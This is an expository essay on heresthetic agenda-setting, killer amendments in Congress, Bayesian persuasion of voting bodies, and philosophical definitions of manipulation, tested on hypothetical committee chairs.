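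If Douglas said no, he would lose support in Illinois, but if he said yes, he would anger southern Democrats, whom he needed for a presidential campaign in 1860. He said yes, arguing that slavery could not survive without local regulations, which settlers could refuse to pass. He kept his Senate seat. Two years later the Democratic Party split, southern Democrats ran John Breckinridge against him, and Lincoln became president with about 40 per cent of the popular vote.

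In Riker's account, Lincoln's question trapped Douglas whichever way he answered. It also did not interfere with voters' reasoning. Lincoln did not misrepresent Douglas, and arguably he cleared up a misunderstanding, since Douglas's vague position on slavery had let Democrats in both North and South think he agreed with them. The question drew attention to an issue everybody knew about, and the answer gave voters a clearer idea of where Douglas stood.

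It is hard to show that the question had the effect Riker describes. Douglas had given much the same answer in earlier speeches, and he had already broken with southern Democrats over a proslavery constitution for Kansas. The exchange at Freeport therefore did not create his position, though it may have made it better known. This counts against the older view, set out in *Crisis of the House Divided*, a book about the debates, that Lincoln forced Douglas to take a position that caused a new and more disastrous split in his party.

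It is also unclear whether the split decided the election. Lincoln needed 152 electoral votes, and he would still have had 169 if all the votes against him in each state had gone to a single opponent. A united Democratic Party might have won over more voters, so this arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, but it weakens the case that Freeport led to Lincoln's presidency.

Riker placed the episode in a longer story. In Mackie's (2009) summary, leading Democrats used the Missouri Compromise of 1820 to keep slavery off the agenda, so that politics was mainly a contest between farming and commercial interests. Northern Whigs, the weaker party, then looked for an issue that would divide the Democrats. On this view, their first attempt was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the last and most successful was Lincoln's election. Many of those who raised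 the issue also believed that slavery was wrong, which an explanation based only on strategy leaves out.

Riker also claimed that the voters' preferences in 1860 formed a cycle. The blog post *1860 and electoral systems* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2008) describes this as the claim that Lincoln, Douglas and the fourth candidate, John Bell, could each have won under some voting rule. Nobody polled the voters about their second and third choices, so any such claim depends on estimates. *Antebellum politics concluded* (Mackie, 2009) uses estimates under which Douglas wins every paired comparison, as well as under four other rules, including a run-off between the two leading candidates.

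If Mackie is right, Douglas was the Condorcet winner and lost because the actual election rule counted only first choices, state by state. The slavery issue would still have divided his supporters, but there would have been no cycle to exploit. Mackie adds that the South might have seceded even if Douglas had won.

### Magnuson and the nerve gas

A smaller case better shows how a new issue can change votes within a single debate. In 1970 the Defense Department planned to move nerve gas from Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American administration, to a depot in Oregon. The route ran through Washington state, and Warren Magnuson, one of that state's senators, supported an amendment to stop the shipment.

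As Riker tells it, Magnuson's side could not expect to win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, because the danger was local and senators from other regions had little reason to oppose the military over it. Magnuson instead connected the shipment with the government's negotiations to return Okinawa to Japan. He argued that the Senate had already asserted its right to a say in any such agreement, so a president who went ahead with the shipment would be ignoring the Senate. Senators who were indifferent to where the gas went objected to the Senate being ignored, and the amendment passed.

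Magnuson left the proposal as it was and gave his colleagues another reason to vote for it. He either pointed out a connection with Okinawa that they had not seen or shifted their attention to one they had, and he did not need to deceive them in either case. Like McClurg's motion in 1787, this was heresthetic mixed with persuasion, since Magnuson made an argument in a speech.

Riker's causal claim is hard to check because the Senate did not vote on the shipment before Magnuson spoke. Some senators may have worried about the gas, and others may have distrusted the executive because of the war in Vietnam. A senator who already agreed with Magnuson might have welcomed the constitutional argument as a respectable reason to give in public.

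### The cycle behind a wrecking amendment

Wrecking amendments, which scholars of Congress call killer amendments, leave better records because legislators vote on the amendment as well as on the final bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out three conditions for a killer amendment: the original bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill beats the original, and the status quo beats the amended bill. Together these form a majority cycle. The smallest example has three legislators.

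| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Original bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
| Legislator 2 | Amended bill | Original bill | Status quo |
| Legislator 3 | Status quo | Amended bill | Original bill |

Legislator 3 wants no bill at all, but legislators 1 and 2 both prefer the original bill to the status quo, so he proposes the amendment. Legislator 2 prefers the amended bill to the original and votes with him, so the amended bill replaces the original. In the final vote, legislator 1 joins legislator 3 to defeat it. Legislator 2 votes for what she prefers at each stage but ends up with no bill, her last choice.

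An amendment kills a bill only if all three conditions hold. If the original bill lacked majority support, it would have failed without the amendment. If a majority preferred the original to the amended version, the amendment could not have passed. If a majority prefers the amended version to the status quo, the bill passes in its amended form.

The new clause usually has to raise a new issue. Suppose a bill increases spending and its opponents propose an even larger increase. If everyone votes sincerely, a majority that prefers the original bill will reject the amendment. The exception is when opponents who dislike all spending vote strategically with those who want the most. Together they can make the bill too expensive for the members in the middle. Finocchiaro and Jenkins exclude this pattern from their search because earlier work on Congress had found little systematic evidence that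 it happened often.

Legislator 2 could defeat the plan by voting against an amendment that she likes. Legislators know one another's views fairly well, so it is puzzling that killer amendments ever succeed. This may be partly because some members misjudge the later vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think that party leaders and colleagues would usually warn them, and that pressure from constituents is a more important reason. If constituents feel strongly about the amendment's subject, legislator 2 may be unable to explain to them why she voted against it. She then votes for it even though she can see that the bill will fail.

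This complicates the idea that wrecking amendments leave legislators' reasoning intact. Legislator 2 fully understands her position, but the amender has made her choose in public between the bill and her reputation, and he may have insisted on a recorded vote to force that choice. He didn't create her constituents' opinions, and answering to her constituents is part of her job, so this is much milder than Smith's threat to the admitting officer. It is still closer to pressure than anything the chair with the empty building did.

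### DePew and the election of senators

Until 1913 state legislatures chose the members of the United States Senate. By 1902 the House of Representatives had repeatedly passed a constitutional amendment to let the people elect senators. Southern Democrats supported the change. Chauncey DePew, a Republican senator from New York who opposed it, proposed adding a clause that would make voting qualifications uniform across the states and give Congress power over the conduct of elections.

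The southern states were using their own election laws to keep Black citizens from voting, and their senators could not accept federal supervision. Northern Republicans would have found it awkward to vote against equal treatment at the polls. Riker thought DePew had no serious interest in Black voters' rights and that his tactic delayed the direct election of senators by about a decade.

This case differs from the example with three legislators because of the voting rule. A simple majority of the Senate can add a clause to a constitutional amendment, but approving the whole text requires two-thirds. An opponent therefore needs to turn just over a third of the members against the amended version. He can succeed even when most senators prefer that version to the status quo, in which case there is no majority cycle.

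The Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced direct election of senators, left Congress's existing power over senatorial elections in place. Many southerners disliked the text for that reason, but it eventually won two thirds of the Senate. By then the Senate's membership had changed and public demand for reform had grown, which may explain the delay at least as well as DePew's clause does. Mackie includes the case among the alleged cycles that he rejects.

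### The Powell amendment

The most disputed case is a 1956 bill that would have given states federal money to build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democratic congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

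Riker saw three groups behind these votes, with the same rankings as the three legislators. Northern Democrats (legislator 2) wanted the money and preferred to have Powell's condition attached. Southern Democrats (legislator 1) wanted the money but preferred no bill to one with the condition. Many Republicans (legislator 3) opposed federal aid to schools, and they voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

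Powell differs from legislator 3 because he believed in the clause he was adding and was pointing out a real consequence of leaving it out. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* (March 1956) reports his argument that federal money would help southern districts get round the law. New schools sited for segregation would also be in the wrong places once it ended. If anyone used the amendment to kill the bill, it was the Republicans who voted for it without wanting the result. The Crimson thought the threat was already having an effect months before the vote, with the bill stuck in the House Rules Committee.

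The members never voted on the bill without Powell's condition, so nobody can be sure it would have passed. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned this in 1990, as did John Gilmour in a 2001 article subtitled "An Obituary". Mackie's *Assuming irrational actors* (2009) also challenges Riker's interpretation. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, all these critics doubt that most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If southerners would have voted against it anyway, Powell's amendment only gave them a convenient reason to do so.

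The final vote shows roughly how many southern votes Riker's argument requires. If the same 418 members had voted on the original bill, at least sixteen more members would have had to switch from no to yes than from yes to no for it to pass. Some northern members may have supported the bill only because of Powell's condition, and each of them would raise the number of southerners required.

Evidence from the party's records favours Riker. Before the vote, Democratic leaders asked their members how they would vote on the bill without amendments. C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues examined these counts in 2003 and found that enough southern Democrats were recorded as supporting the bill, or leaning towards it, for it to pass easily. Members might not have voted as they told their leaders they would, and some may have promised support for a bill they expected to fail. But the counts record members'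 own statements of how they would vote on the unamended bill, whereas the critics had to infer this from other evidence. The counts make Powell's amendment the best-supported example of a killer amendment, though it is now a less clear example of one person's cunning.

### How often wrecking amendments succeed

Memorable stories cannot show how common a tactic is, because nobody writes about the attempts that failed. Political scientists have therefore tried to count.

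John Wilkerson examined 76 alleged killer amendments that Congress considered between 1993 and 1996 and could not attribute the defeat of any bill to them. He also found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare, which makes it less likely that legislators save most threatened bills by voting against amendments they like. Perhaps the necessary cycle seldom arises, or party leaders keep dangerous amendments from reaching a vote.

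Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger asked in 2003 why any killer amendment should succeed. Earlier scholars had identified three that did, the Wilmot Proviso, the DePew amendment and the Powell amendment, and Jenkins and Munger added two from the years after the Civil War. All five concerned race, on which constituents held strong views and could easily understand a vote. This fits the explanation that legislators were afraid to vote strategically. One of the new cases, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, is unusual because the House also voted on the original bill two months after the amendment killed it.

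Finocchiaro and Jenkins made the first systematic search over a long period, covering recorded House votes from 1953 to 2004. They began with every measure that the House defeated in a recorded final vote, then compared legislators' estimated positions on two underlying issues with their votes on each amendment and on the final measure. If the same division among legislators explained both votes, the amendment had probably just made the bill stronger or weaker.

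| Stage of the search | Measures left |
|---|---|
| Defeated in a recorded final vote | 134 |
| Amended by a recorded vote before their defeat | 26 |
| Voting pattern consistent with a second issue | 20 |
| Still possible after further statistical tests | 8 |
| Likely cases after a review of the historical evidence | At most 5 |

The Powell amendment is one of the five. The other four, which Finocchiaro and Jenkins count as new discoveries, include a 1974 sugar bill to which the House added protections for farm workers, a 1977 budget resolution to which it added defence spending, and a 1983 spending bill to which it added limits on paying for abortions. Issues other than race can therefore have this effect.

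In the budget and abortion cases, the sponsors may have wanted the policy more than they wanted to defeat the bill. Because an amendment can defeat a bill by accident, the number of killer amendments can exceed the number of successful schemes. The fourth new case seems to be a 1982 amendment to an alternative version of a budget resolution, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins concede that it does not meet the traditional definition of a killer amendment.

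These figures could understate the tactic's influence. Leaders may drop a bill because they expect a killer amendment, or buy off the amendment's sponsor, and neither would appear in a list of votes. The search also covered only one chamber. But the four new cases rest on preliminary evidence, and all of the likely cases predate the mid-1980s, after which House leaders tightened their control over amendments.

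Even if all five are genuine, they amount to about one per decade in the House and fewer than 4 per cent of the measures it defeated in recorded final votes. The earlier examples bring the total to nine in more than 150 years of congressional history, and several of the nine are disputed. No comparable count exists for speeches like Magnuson's or questions like Lincoln's, which leave no separate vote to examine.

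## Can accurate information lead careful voters to a result that harms them?

A chair who leaves the options and issues alone can still choose what the members learn. The obvious way is to withhold information, such as the survey of clinic patients. But a person can also tell everyone an important truth and thereby steer the vote to a result that every voter had good reason to fear beforehand.

### A truth that passes a bad reform

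Jan, Kim and Leo are voting on a reform that will cost one of them 3 and give the other two 1 each. None of them knows who will lose, and each thinks the three possibilities equally likely. If the reform passes, each can therefore expect

⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 1 = −⅓

If it fails, each gets 0, so all three vote no.

Now suppose an expert who wants the reform finds out who the loser is and truthfully tells all three voters. If the loser is Leo, Jan and Kim know they will gain 1 each, so they pass the reform by two votes to one. The same thing happens if the loser is Jan or Kim. Since the reform always passes when the expert names the loser, each voter's expected loss before she speaks is 1/3, compared with zero if she stays silent.

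Each reform benefits two of the three voters, so all three lose only in expectation. If such reforms keep coming up, though, all three can actually lose. After three reforms with a different loser each time, each voter has gained 1 twice and lost 3 once, and is 1 worse off.

A voter can't protect herself by refusing to listen. Suppose Jan doesn't listen to the expert and keeps voting no. When Kim or Leo is the loser, that person also votes no and the reform fails. When Jan is the loser, Kim and Leo pass it. She now gets the reform only when it costs her 3, so her expected loss rises from a third to 1. If she won't listen, her best option is to vote yes every time, which brings her expected loss back to a third. The three could agree in advance to reject the reform whatever the expert said, but two of them would want to break the agreement as soon as they heard the loser's name.

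A unanimity rule removes the effect, because the named loser can block the reform. No other announcement would get the reform passed either. The three payoffs always add up to −1, so whatever the voters learn together, at least one of them expects to lose and votes no.

The veto protects them only against people who want the reform to pass. If the loser would lose 1.5 instead of 3, each voter would expect to gain 1/6, and all three would vote yes. An opponent could then stop the reform by naming the loser, who would veto it. Under majority rule, the same announcement would not change the result.

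### Why the same thing cannot happen to a single listener

Economists use the term "Bayesian persuasion" for influencing someone by choosing what evidence to gather, when that person knows how it was gathered and updates her beliefs correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two kinds of error equally bad. The prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result.

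With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect investigation that gives an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees that result knows that the chance of guilt is one half. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

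Thirty innocent people are convicted as a result, but the judge makes the right decision as often as before. Without evidence, she decides 70 cases correctly by acquitting all the innocent. With it, she still decides 70 correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A rational person deciding alone can never expect to lose from extra evidence, because she can ignore it. Jan can ignore the expert too, but she can't stop Kim and Leo from acting on what they have heard.

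Evidence can raise or lower the judge's belief in guilt, but the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief she started with. Here she ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at 0 in 40 cases, which averages to 30 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that her rationality imposes no other limit, so the prosecutor can produce any pattern of beliefs that has the right average. He gains because evidence of guilt sometimes wins a conviction, while evidence of innocence does him no harm, as the judge was going to acquit anyway. More generally, the person choosing the evidence can gain if there is some information he would want to share and the listener has a clear preference for one action before hearing it.

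The model assumes that the prosecutor and the judge start with the same beliefs, that the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same if the prosecutor may hide results but not fake them, as long as the judge still knows what he investigated. She knows that he would have shown her an incriminating result, so she treats his silence as evidence of innocence.

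### Winning different majorities with different results

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) replaces the judge with a group of *n* voters, who pass a proposal if at least *k* of them support it. A politician wants the proposal to pass whatever its merits. She knows no more about its merits than the voters do, but she designs a public test, such as a pilot scheme, and everyone sees the design and the result. The voters share the same starting beliefs, update them correctly and vote for whichever option then looks better to them.

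The main theorem on welfare compares the politician's best test with no test. Under unanimity, no voter can expect to be worse off because of the test. Under any lower threshold, at most *k* − 1 voters can expect to gain, and the rest can expect no change or a loss. With simple majority rule and an odd number of voters, the rest are a majority. If *k* voters could expect to gain, the politician could make the test less informative, so that the proposal passed more often, and still keep their votes.

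Alonso and Câmara's opening example resembles the reform with the numbers reversed. Suppose one of Jan, Kim and Leo will gain 1.1 from a project and the other two will lose 1 each, with each equally likely to win. Each expects to lose 0.3, so without information all three vote no. If they knew who would win, the other two would vote no. The politician therefore designs a test that identifies one of the two losers and reveals nothing else. If the test shows that Leo will lose, Jan and Kim each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. That is an average gain of 0.05, so both vote yes.

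The project always passes, and each time two of the three voters lose, including one who voted for it. With the reform, the expert told the voters everything, and they would have been better off if the expert had said nothing. Here, the voters would have been safe if the expert had told them either nothing or everything, and they are harmed only when the expert tells them part of the truth.

The voters in both examples have conflicting interests, but Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can lose even when all the voters would agree if they knew the facts. Suppose the three voters are voting on a waterworks plan that may be sound, overpriced or unsafe.

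| | Sound | Overpriced | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Payoff to Jan | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Payoff to Kim | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Payoff to Leo | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Everyone wants the plan if it is sound and not otherwise, and thinks an unsafe plan is worse than an overpriced one. Jan mainly fears an unsafe plant, while Kim minds the expense nearly as much as the danger. The politician's best test exploits this difference. It sorts 100 such plans as follows.

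| Result of the test | Plans with this result | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 10 sound, 10 overpriced | Jan and Leo |
| Blue | 20 sound, 5 unsafe | Kim and Leo |
| Red | 55 unsafe | Nobody |

After an amber result, Jan expects to break even, and Alonso and Câmara assume that a voter in that position votes yes. Kim expects a loss and votes no. After a blue result, Kim expects to break even and votes yes, while Jan expects a loss and votes no. Of every 100 plans, 45 pass. Averaged over all 100, Jan loses 0.3, Kim loses 0.2 and Leo gains 0.28.

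Under unanimity the politician must satisfy both Jan and Kim. Her best test then gives a favourable result to the 30 sound plans and the 10 overpriced ones. Jan gains 0.2 on average, Kim breaks even, and Leo gains 0.29, slightly more than under majority rule. Alonso and Câmara show more generally that when voters rank the possibilities in the same order and would agree if fully informed, each does at least as well under unanimity as under any lower threshold. This is because a higher threshold forces the politician to supply better evidence. They suggest that a higher threshold for conviction would similarly make prosecutors who are keener to convict than jurors are present more informative evidence.

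When voters' interests differ more, a higher threshold can also block proposals that many of them want. The model allows only two options, and Alonso and Câmara leave for later work the case where voters investigate for themselves and then discuss what they find.

### An expert whose word nobody can check

The voters in *Persuading Voters* can see how the politician tested the proposal. In *Expert advice to a voting body*, Schnakenberg (2015) studies an expert who already knows what a proposal would do and talks to voters who can't verify what she tells them. His model covers proposals that involve several issues and a broad class of voting rules. He finds that the expert can use her information to lower every voter's expected payoff, and that this can happen under every voting rule that allows a group's preferences to form a cycle.

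The reform example suggests one reason voters might believe an interested expert without proof. The reform passes whichever loser she names, so she gains nothing by naming the wrong person. The example also fits Schnakenberg's finding about cycles. A unanimity rule can't produce a cycle, since every step would have to benefit every member, and it also stops the expert from passing the reform.

Schnakenberg (2017) later tested three remedies in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*: allowing the expert only to endorse or oppose a proposal, encouraging rival experts, and taking one issue at a time. None removed the problem completely, but limiting the expert to endorsements prevented the worst manipulation and preserved some useful communication. In the reform example, an expert who always favours the reform would then be unable to name anybody, and voters would learn nothing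 from her endorsement. A truthful rival would not help them, because the rival would have nothing to add. In the project example, however, a rival could defeat the politician by revealing the second loser.

Large electorates can also be steered. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, consider a majority election with many voters who have information of their own. Without outside influence, the result can match what fully informed voters would choose. But someone who supplies additional information can bring about any pattern of results in some equilibrium, meaning a set of voting strategies that no voter has reason to abandon. All these are mathematical results about what could happen. There is less evidence about how real voters respond, though Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, found in a voting experiment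 that expert opinion can be a "double-edged sword" for groups.

### Selective truth that does mislead

Some speakers use true statements to create a false belief, though nobody in the reform example ends up with one. Suppose a salesman offers a town a water filter that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good filter passes a trial two times in three, and a bad one passes one time in three. The filter passed only one of his three trials, but he tells the town council only that it passed a trial.

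A trusting councillor assumes that there was one trial and that she has heard its result. She raises the probability she gives to the filter being good from one half to two thirds. A councillor who knows that the salesman ran three trials and reports only passes can work out that the filter failed the other two. One pass and two failures are twice as likely with a bad filter as with a good one, so she lowers her probability to one third. Both councillors heard the same true sentence and reasoned correctly from what they believed, but only the second knew how the salesman had chosen what to report.

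This suggests testing whether selective truth misleads by asking whether listeners would change their beliefs about the matter if they learned how the speaker selected the evidence. The trusting councillor would. Jan, Kim and Leo would not, because the loser's name is equally true and complete whatever the expert's reasons for revealing it. The judge wouldn't either, because she has already allowed for the design of the investigation.

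In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) examines a milder form of selection. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She leaves out some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, because she thinks they would lead him astray. Unlike a salesman who hides a bad filter's failures in order to sell it, Anna sincerely believes her conclusion, which may even be correct. Breakey still calls her conduct "rational manipulation", provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to suppress such facts.

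That proviso matters because a listener who expects suppression can defend himself. He can discount what he hears, look for other sources, or decide not to have the conversation. In two of Breakey's examples, the court tells jurors that rules keep some evidence from them, and customers expect a salesman to praise his product. Breakey also accepts that a speaker with little time may concentrate on her best points, but this excuse weakens as the discussion gets longer.

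Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, makes a related distinction between deceiving people and merely leaving them uninformed. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation that the speaker will provide it. On this view, the chair who withholds the survey of clinic patients may deceive the committee if her job is to circulate all the relevant evidence, but she merely leaves the other members uninformed if everyone knows that each side brings its own surveys.

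Knowing that a speaker is biased protects people more reliably from false beliefs than from bad results. *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2018) shows that voters may set aside their own information and vote as an expert wishes even though they know she is biased. The voters in the reform example could know everything about their expert's motives and still pass the reform.

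### Manipulation, or a rule that lets majorities shift costs?

Arguably, the expert in the reform example manipulates nobody, and the fault lies with majority rule. If a clerk had accidentally posted the loser's name on a noticeboard, the vote would have gone the same way. Majority rule lets two people gain 1 each while the third loses 3, and only their ignorance of who would lose had kept them from doing so. If the winners had to compensate the loser, the reform would fail even under majority rule, because they would gain 2 between them and owe 3.

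An expert who withheld the name to stop the reform would also be using information to decide the vote. *Information transmission and voting* (Guo, 2021) describes a committee with one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one unbiased member. When their preferences differ enough, an unbiased member who holds private evidence withholds it so that the other two members' votes cancel out.

The expert's conduct is arguably manipulation. Before she speaks, all three voters would prefer her to say nothing, and each would be right. She discloses the name because she has worked out that it will get round this shared preference by giving two of them a reason to abandon the third. An accident could have had the same effect, but that does not excuse her, any more than the possibility of a landslide excuses someone who blocks a road on purpose. Her conduct also fits Riker's description of heresthetic,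 since she arranges the situation so that a majority willingly accepts what she wants.

With all the facts, the group would still have passed the reform under the same voting rule. The expert only brought about that decision, which favours blaming the rule. But a fully informed majority would have rejected the project every time, and would have rejected the 15 overpriced or unsafe waterworks plans that passed. A bad waterworks plan hurts all three voters, so nobody shifts a loss onto anyone else. Majority rule makes these results possible, but they also depend on the politician's choice of test. She tells no lies and conceals nothing she knows, since she learns only what the test reveals to everyone. If she manipulates the voters, she does it by choosing a test that leaves some facts unknown to everyone.

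## Do definitions of manipulation written for individuals cover these cases?

Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation by thinking about one person influencing another, as when Iago makes Othello suspect his wife. We can test whether these definitions cover someone who steers a group by applying each to the same three chairs.

The *open chair* presides over Ann, Ben and Cal, whose preferences form a majority cycle. Ann ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cal ranks them C, A, B. By custom, they vote at each step for the option they prefer. The chair wants A. She has asked each member privately for a ranking and worked out that A will win only if it enters the voting last. She tells the committee all of this, then puts B against C and the winner against A. The members keep to their custom, and A wins.

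The *silent chair* uses the same order and gets the same votes, but she doesn't tell the members one another's rankings or why she chose the order. They assume the order is routine.

The *omitting chair* runs the committee of five in which M would beat both X and Y. She wants Y, and only she can put options on the ballot, so she leaves M off. Everybody knows M exists, but she doesn't explain why it is missing. Y beats X three votes to two.

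The open chair and the silent chair steer the group in the same way and differ only in what they tell the members. If a definition covers the silent chair but not the open one, it must do so because of the concealment.

### Bypassing or impairing reason

In *An Elusive Concept*, the first chapter of his book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) finds that the most popular approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as people imagine, and a misleading argument subverts it. None of the three chairs bypasses or subverts the members' reason. Ann, for example, votes for A over B because she prefers A.

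Joseph Raz's version excludes the omitting chair for a second reason, because on his view manipulation doesn't change a person's options. Raz was contrasting manipulation with coercion, but the chair doesn't coerce anyone in the usual sense either, since she makes no threats.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulating people as "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons" (quoted in *The Ethics of Manipulation*). On this definition, manipulation need not bypass reason. The target either fails to do what he has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

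This might cover what the silent chair does to Ben. If he had voted for C in the first round, C would have won and gone on to beat A, giving him his second choice instead of his last. If Ben's reasons for voting concern the final result, he failed to act on them, and the chair made this more likely by keeping the rankings to herself. If they concern only which of two options is better, he voted correctly. The open chair told him everything he needed, so she didn't interfere. The omitting chair didn't either, since her members responded correctly to their reasons for choosing between X and Y.

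Renzo's explanation of why manipulation is wrong fits the chairs better than his definition does. He thinks manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses the target's capacity to act on reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. All three chairs do this, because they rely on members to vote sensibly. But Renzo is explaining what is wrong with making people fall short of their reasons, and these members need not fall short.

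The philosopher Moti Gorin's definition arguably covers all three chairs. He counts deliberate, non-coercive influence as manipulation if it meets any of four conditions. One is that the manipulator believes the target has a good reason to act but isn't motivated by that reason herself. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) describes one of his examples, a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. Similarly, the omitting chair gets M's lone supporter to vote for Y over X. He has a good reason to do so, since he prefers Y to X, but she acts because she wants Y herself. Announcing this would not change her motive, so she would still be manipulating him.

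But Gorin's condition also covers much else. Cohen points out that if everyone always has some selfish motive, almost all good advice counts as manipulation. He also argues that an ulterior motive matters more in some circumstances than in others. In his example, David recommends a party to Dina on the grounds that she would meet people useful to her career, but he really hopes she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation if Dina asked for David's opinion, but is if David sought her out knowing that she was attracted to him. Gorin's definition has no criterion for when such details matter. A chair who has to put the votes in some order seems more like David when Dina asked for his opinion, whereas the chair who left something out didn't have to.

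### Hidden influence

Alan Ware's definition in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) requires that the target not understand the influence. It also requires the manipulator to restrict or "structure" the target's alternatives, and to be in a position where people would normally hold her morally responsible for the results.

Restricting alternatives sounds like what the omitting chair does. Noggle doubts that "structuring" refers to the options themselves, because Ware's example is withholding information, which affects how a person chooses rather than which options they have. But he presumes that Ware mentioned limiting alternatives in order to cover situational manipulation, at least when it changes someone's choice. In a 2011 summary of a view like Ware's, the political theorist Keith Dowding said more explicitly that the restriction might be "a physical reduction" in the alternatives.

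On this reading, the omitting chair manipulates her members if they don't understand the omission's effect. They can see that M is missing, but the supporters of X may not realise that only M could have stopped Y. The silent chair restricts alternatives less obviously, since all three options reach a vote, but she prevents a direct vote between C and A.

On Ware's view, the open chair manipulates nobody. In a footnote, he considers parents who say that a child "really knows how to manipulate" them even though they saw what the child was doing. Ware thinks they are using the wrong word, because people who understand how someone is influencing them are not being manipulated. The child may have blackmailed them instead. The chair's steering otherwise fits Ware's definition, but it counts as manipulation only if the members don't understand how the chair is influencing them.

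Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "hidden influence", which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Noggle notes that they do not count limiting options as manipulation. The silent chair's influence is hidden, because Ben could discover it only by asking the others for their rankings and working through the possible orders. The omitting chair is a borderline case, because anyone can see that an option is missing from the ballot but some people won't see what effect this has.

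People can also be told about a procedure without understanding it. Noggle reports an argument by Andrew Sabl (2011) that politicians can obscure their manoeuvres by releasing a large amount of procedural information with a biased explanation of what it means. Outsiders often have no good reason to spend the time needed to work out what the politicians are doing. If the open chair had read out forty pages of standing orders instead of explaining her plan in a few sentences, she would have disclosed a lot, but Ben still would not have understood the plan.

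Some philosophers think the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Gregory Whitfield, who thinks that even a committee can be a victim, requires methods that "obscure and render deniable" what the manipulator intends. On these views, whether the silent chair manipulates the members depends on what they expect. Her silence leaves them with a false belief about her aims if they trust her to choose a neutral order, but it may not if they know that every chair favours her own side.

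Noggle objects that definitions based on concealment miss what bothers people about tactics such as gerrymandering, which is that someone is exploiting the rules to gain power. Gerrymanderers have reason to hide their intentions, but so do car thieves, and secrecy isn't what makes their act theft.

### Deception against the putative will

Robert Goodin, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), defined manipulation as power exercised "deceptively" and "against the putative will of its objects". A person's putative will is what he would have chosen without the interference. The definition requires both conditions, and a chair can meet one without the other.

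The chair who omits M acts against some members' putative will, since M's supporter and the two supporters of X would have chosen M over Y. But she deceives the members only if she lets them believe something false, such as that the rules exclude M. Goodin's definition therefore doesn't cover the omission on its own, however much the members lose by it.

The silent chair is a difficult case because it is hard to show that she led the members, or the group, to act against their putative will. She may have deceived members who trusted her to be neutral, but each of them voted for the option they preferred in each pair, and would have done so in any order. It is also unclear what the group would have chosen without her, since one of the other two orders leads to B and the other to C. There is therefore no single result that she prevented.

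A definition that dropped the requirement of deception and counted any influence against people's putative will as manipulative would include coercion, and even honest persuasion can lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done. Jongepier and Klenk make a related point about harm, arguing that the result of an influence cannot by itself define manipulation because people can end up with the same result in many different ways. For example, M would also have been missing from the ballot if its supporter had forgotten a deadline. To cover the omitting chair, a definition has to specify something about how she produced the result. Goodin's definition specifies deception, which doesn't apply to her.

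### Bad reasons and faulty states of mind

Claudia Mills (1995) wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Anne Barnhill (2014) defined manipulation as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against his or her interest. Noggle had earlier defined it similarly, as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "to violate these norms", such as the norm that beliefs should be true.

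Such definitions don't fit an agenda setter, partly because they are based on examples in which the manipulator works on the target's mind or habits. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle lists deception, tempting, inciting, insinuating, conditioning and playing on emotions. One of his cases is a story in which students supposedly got the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

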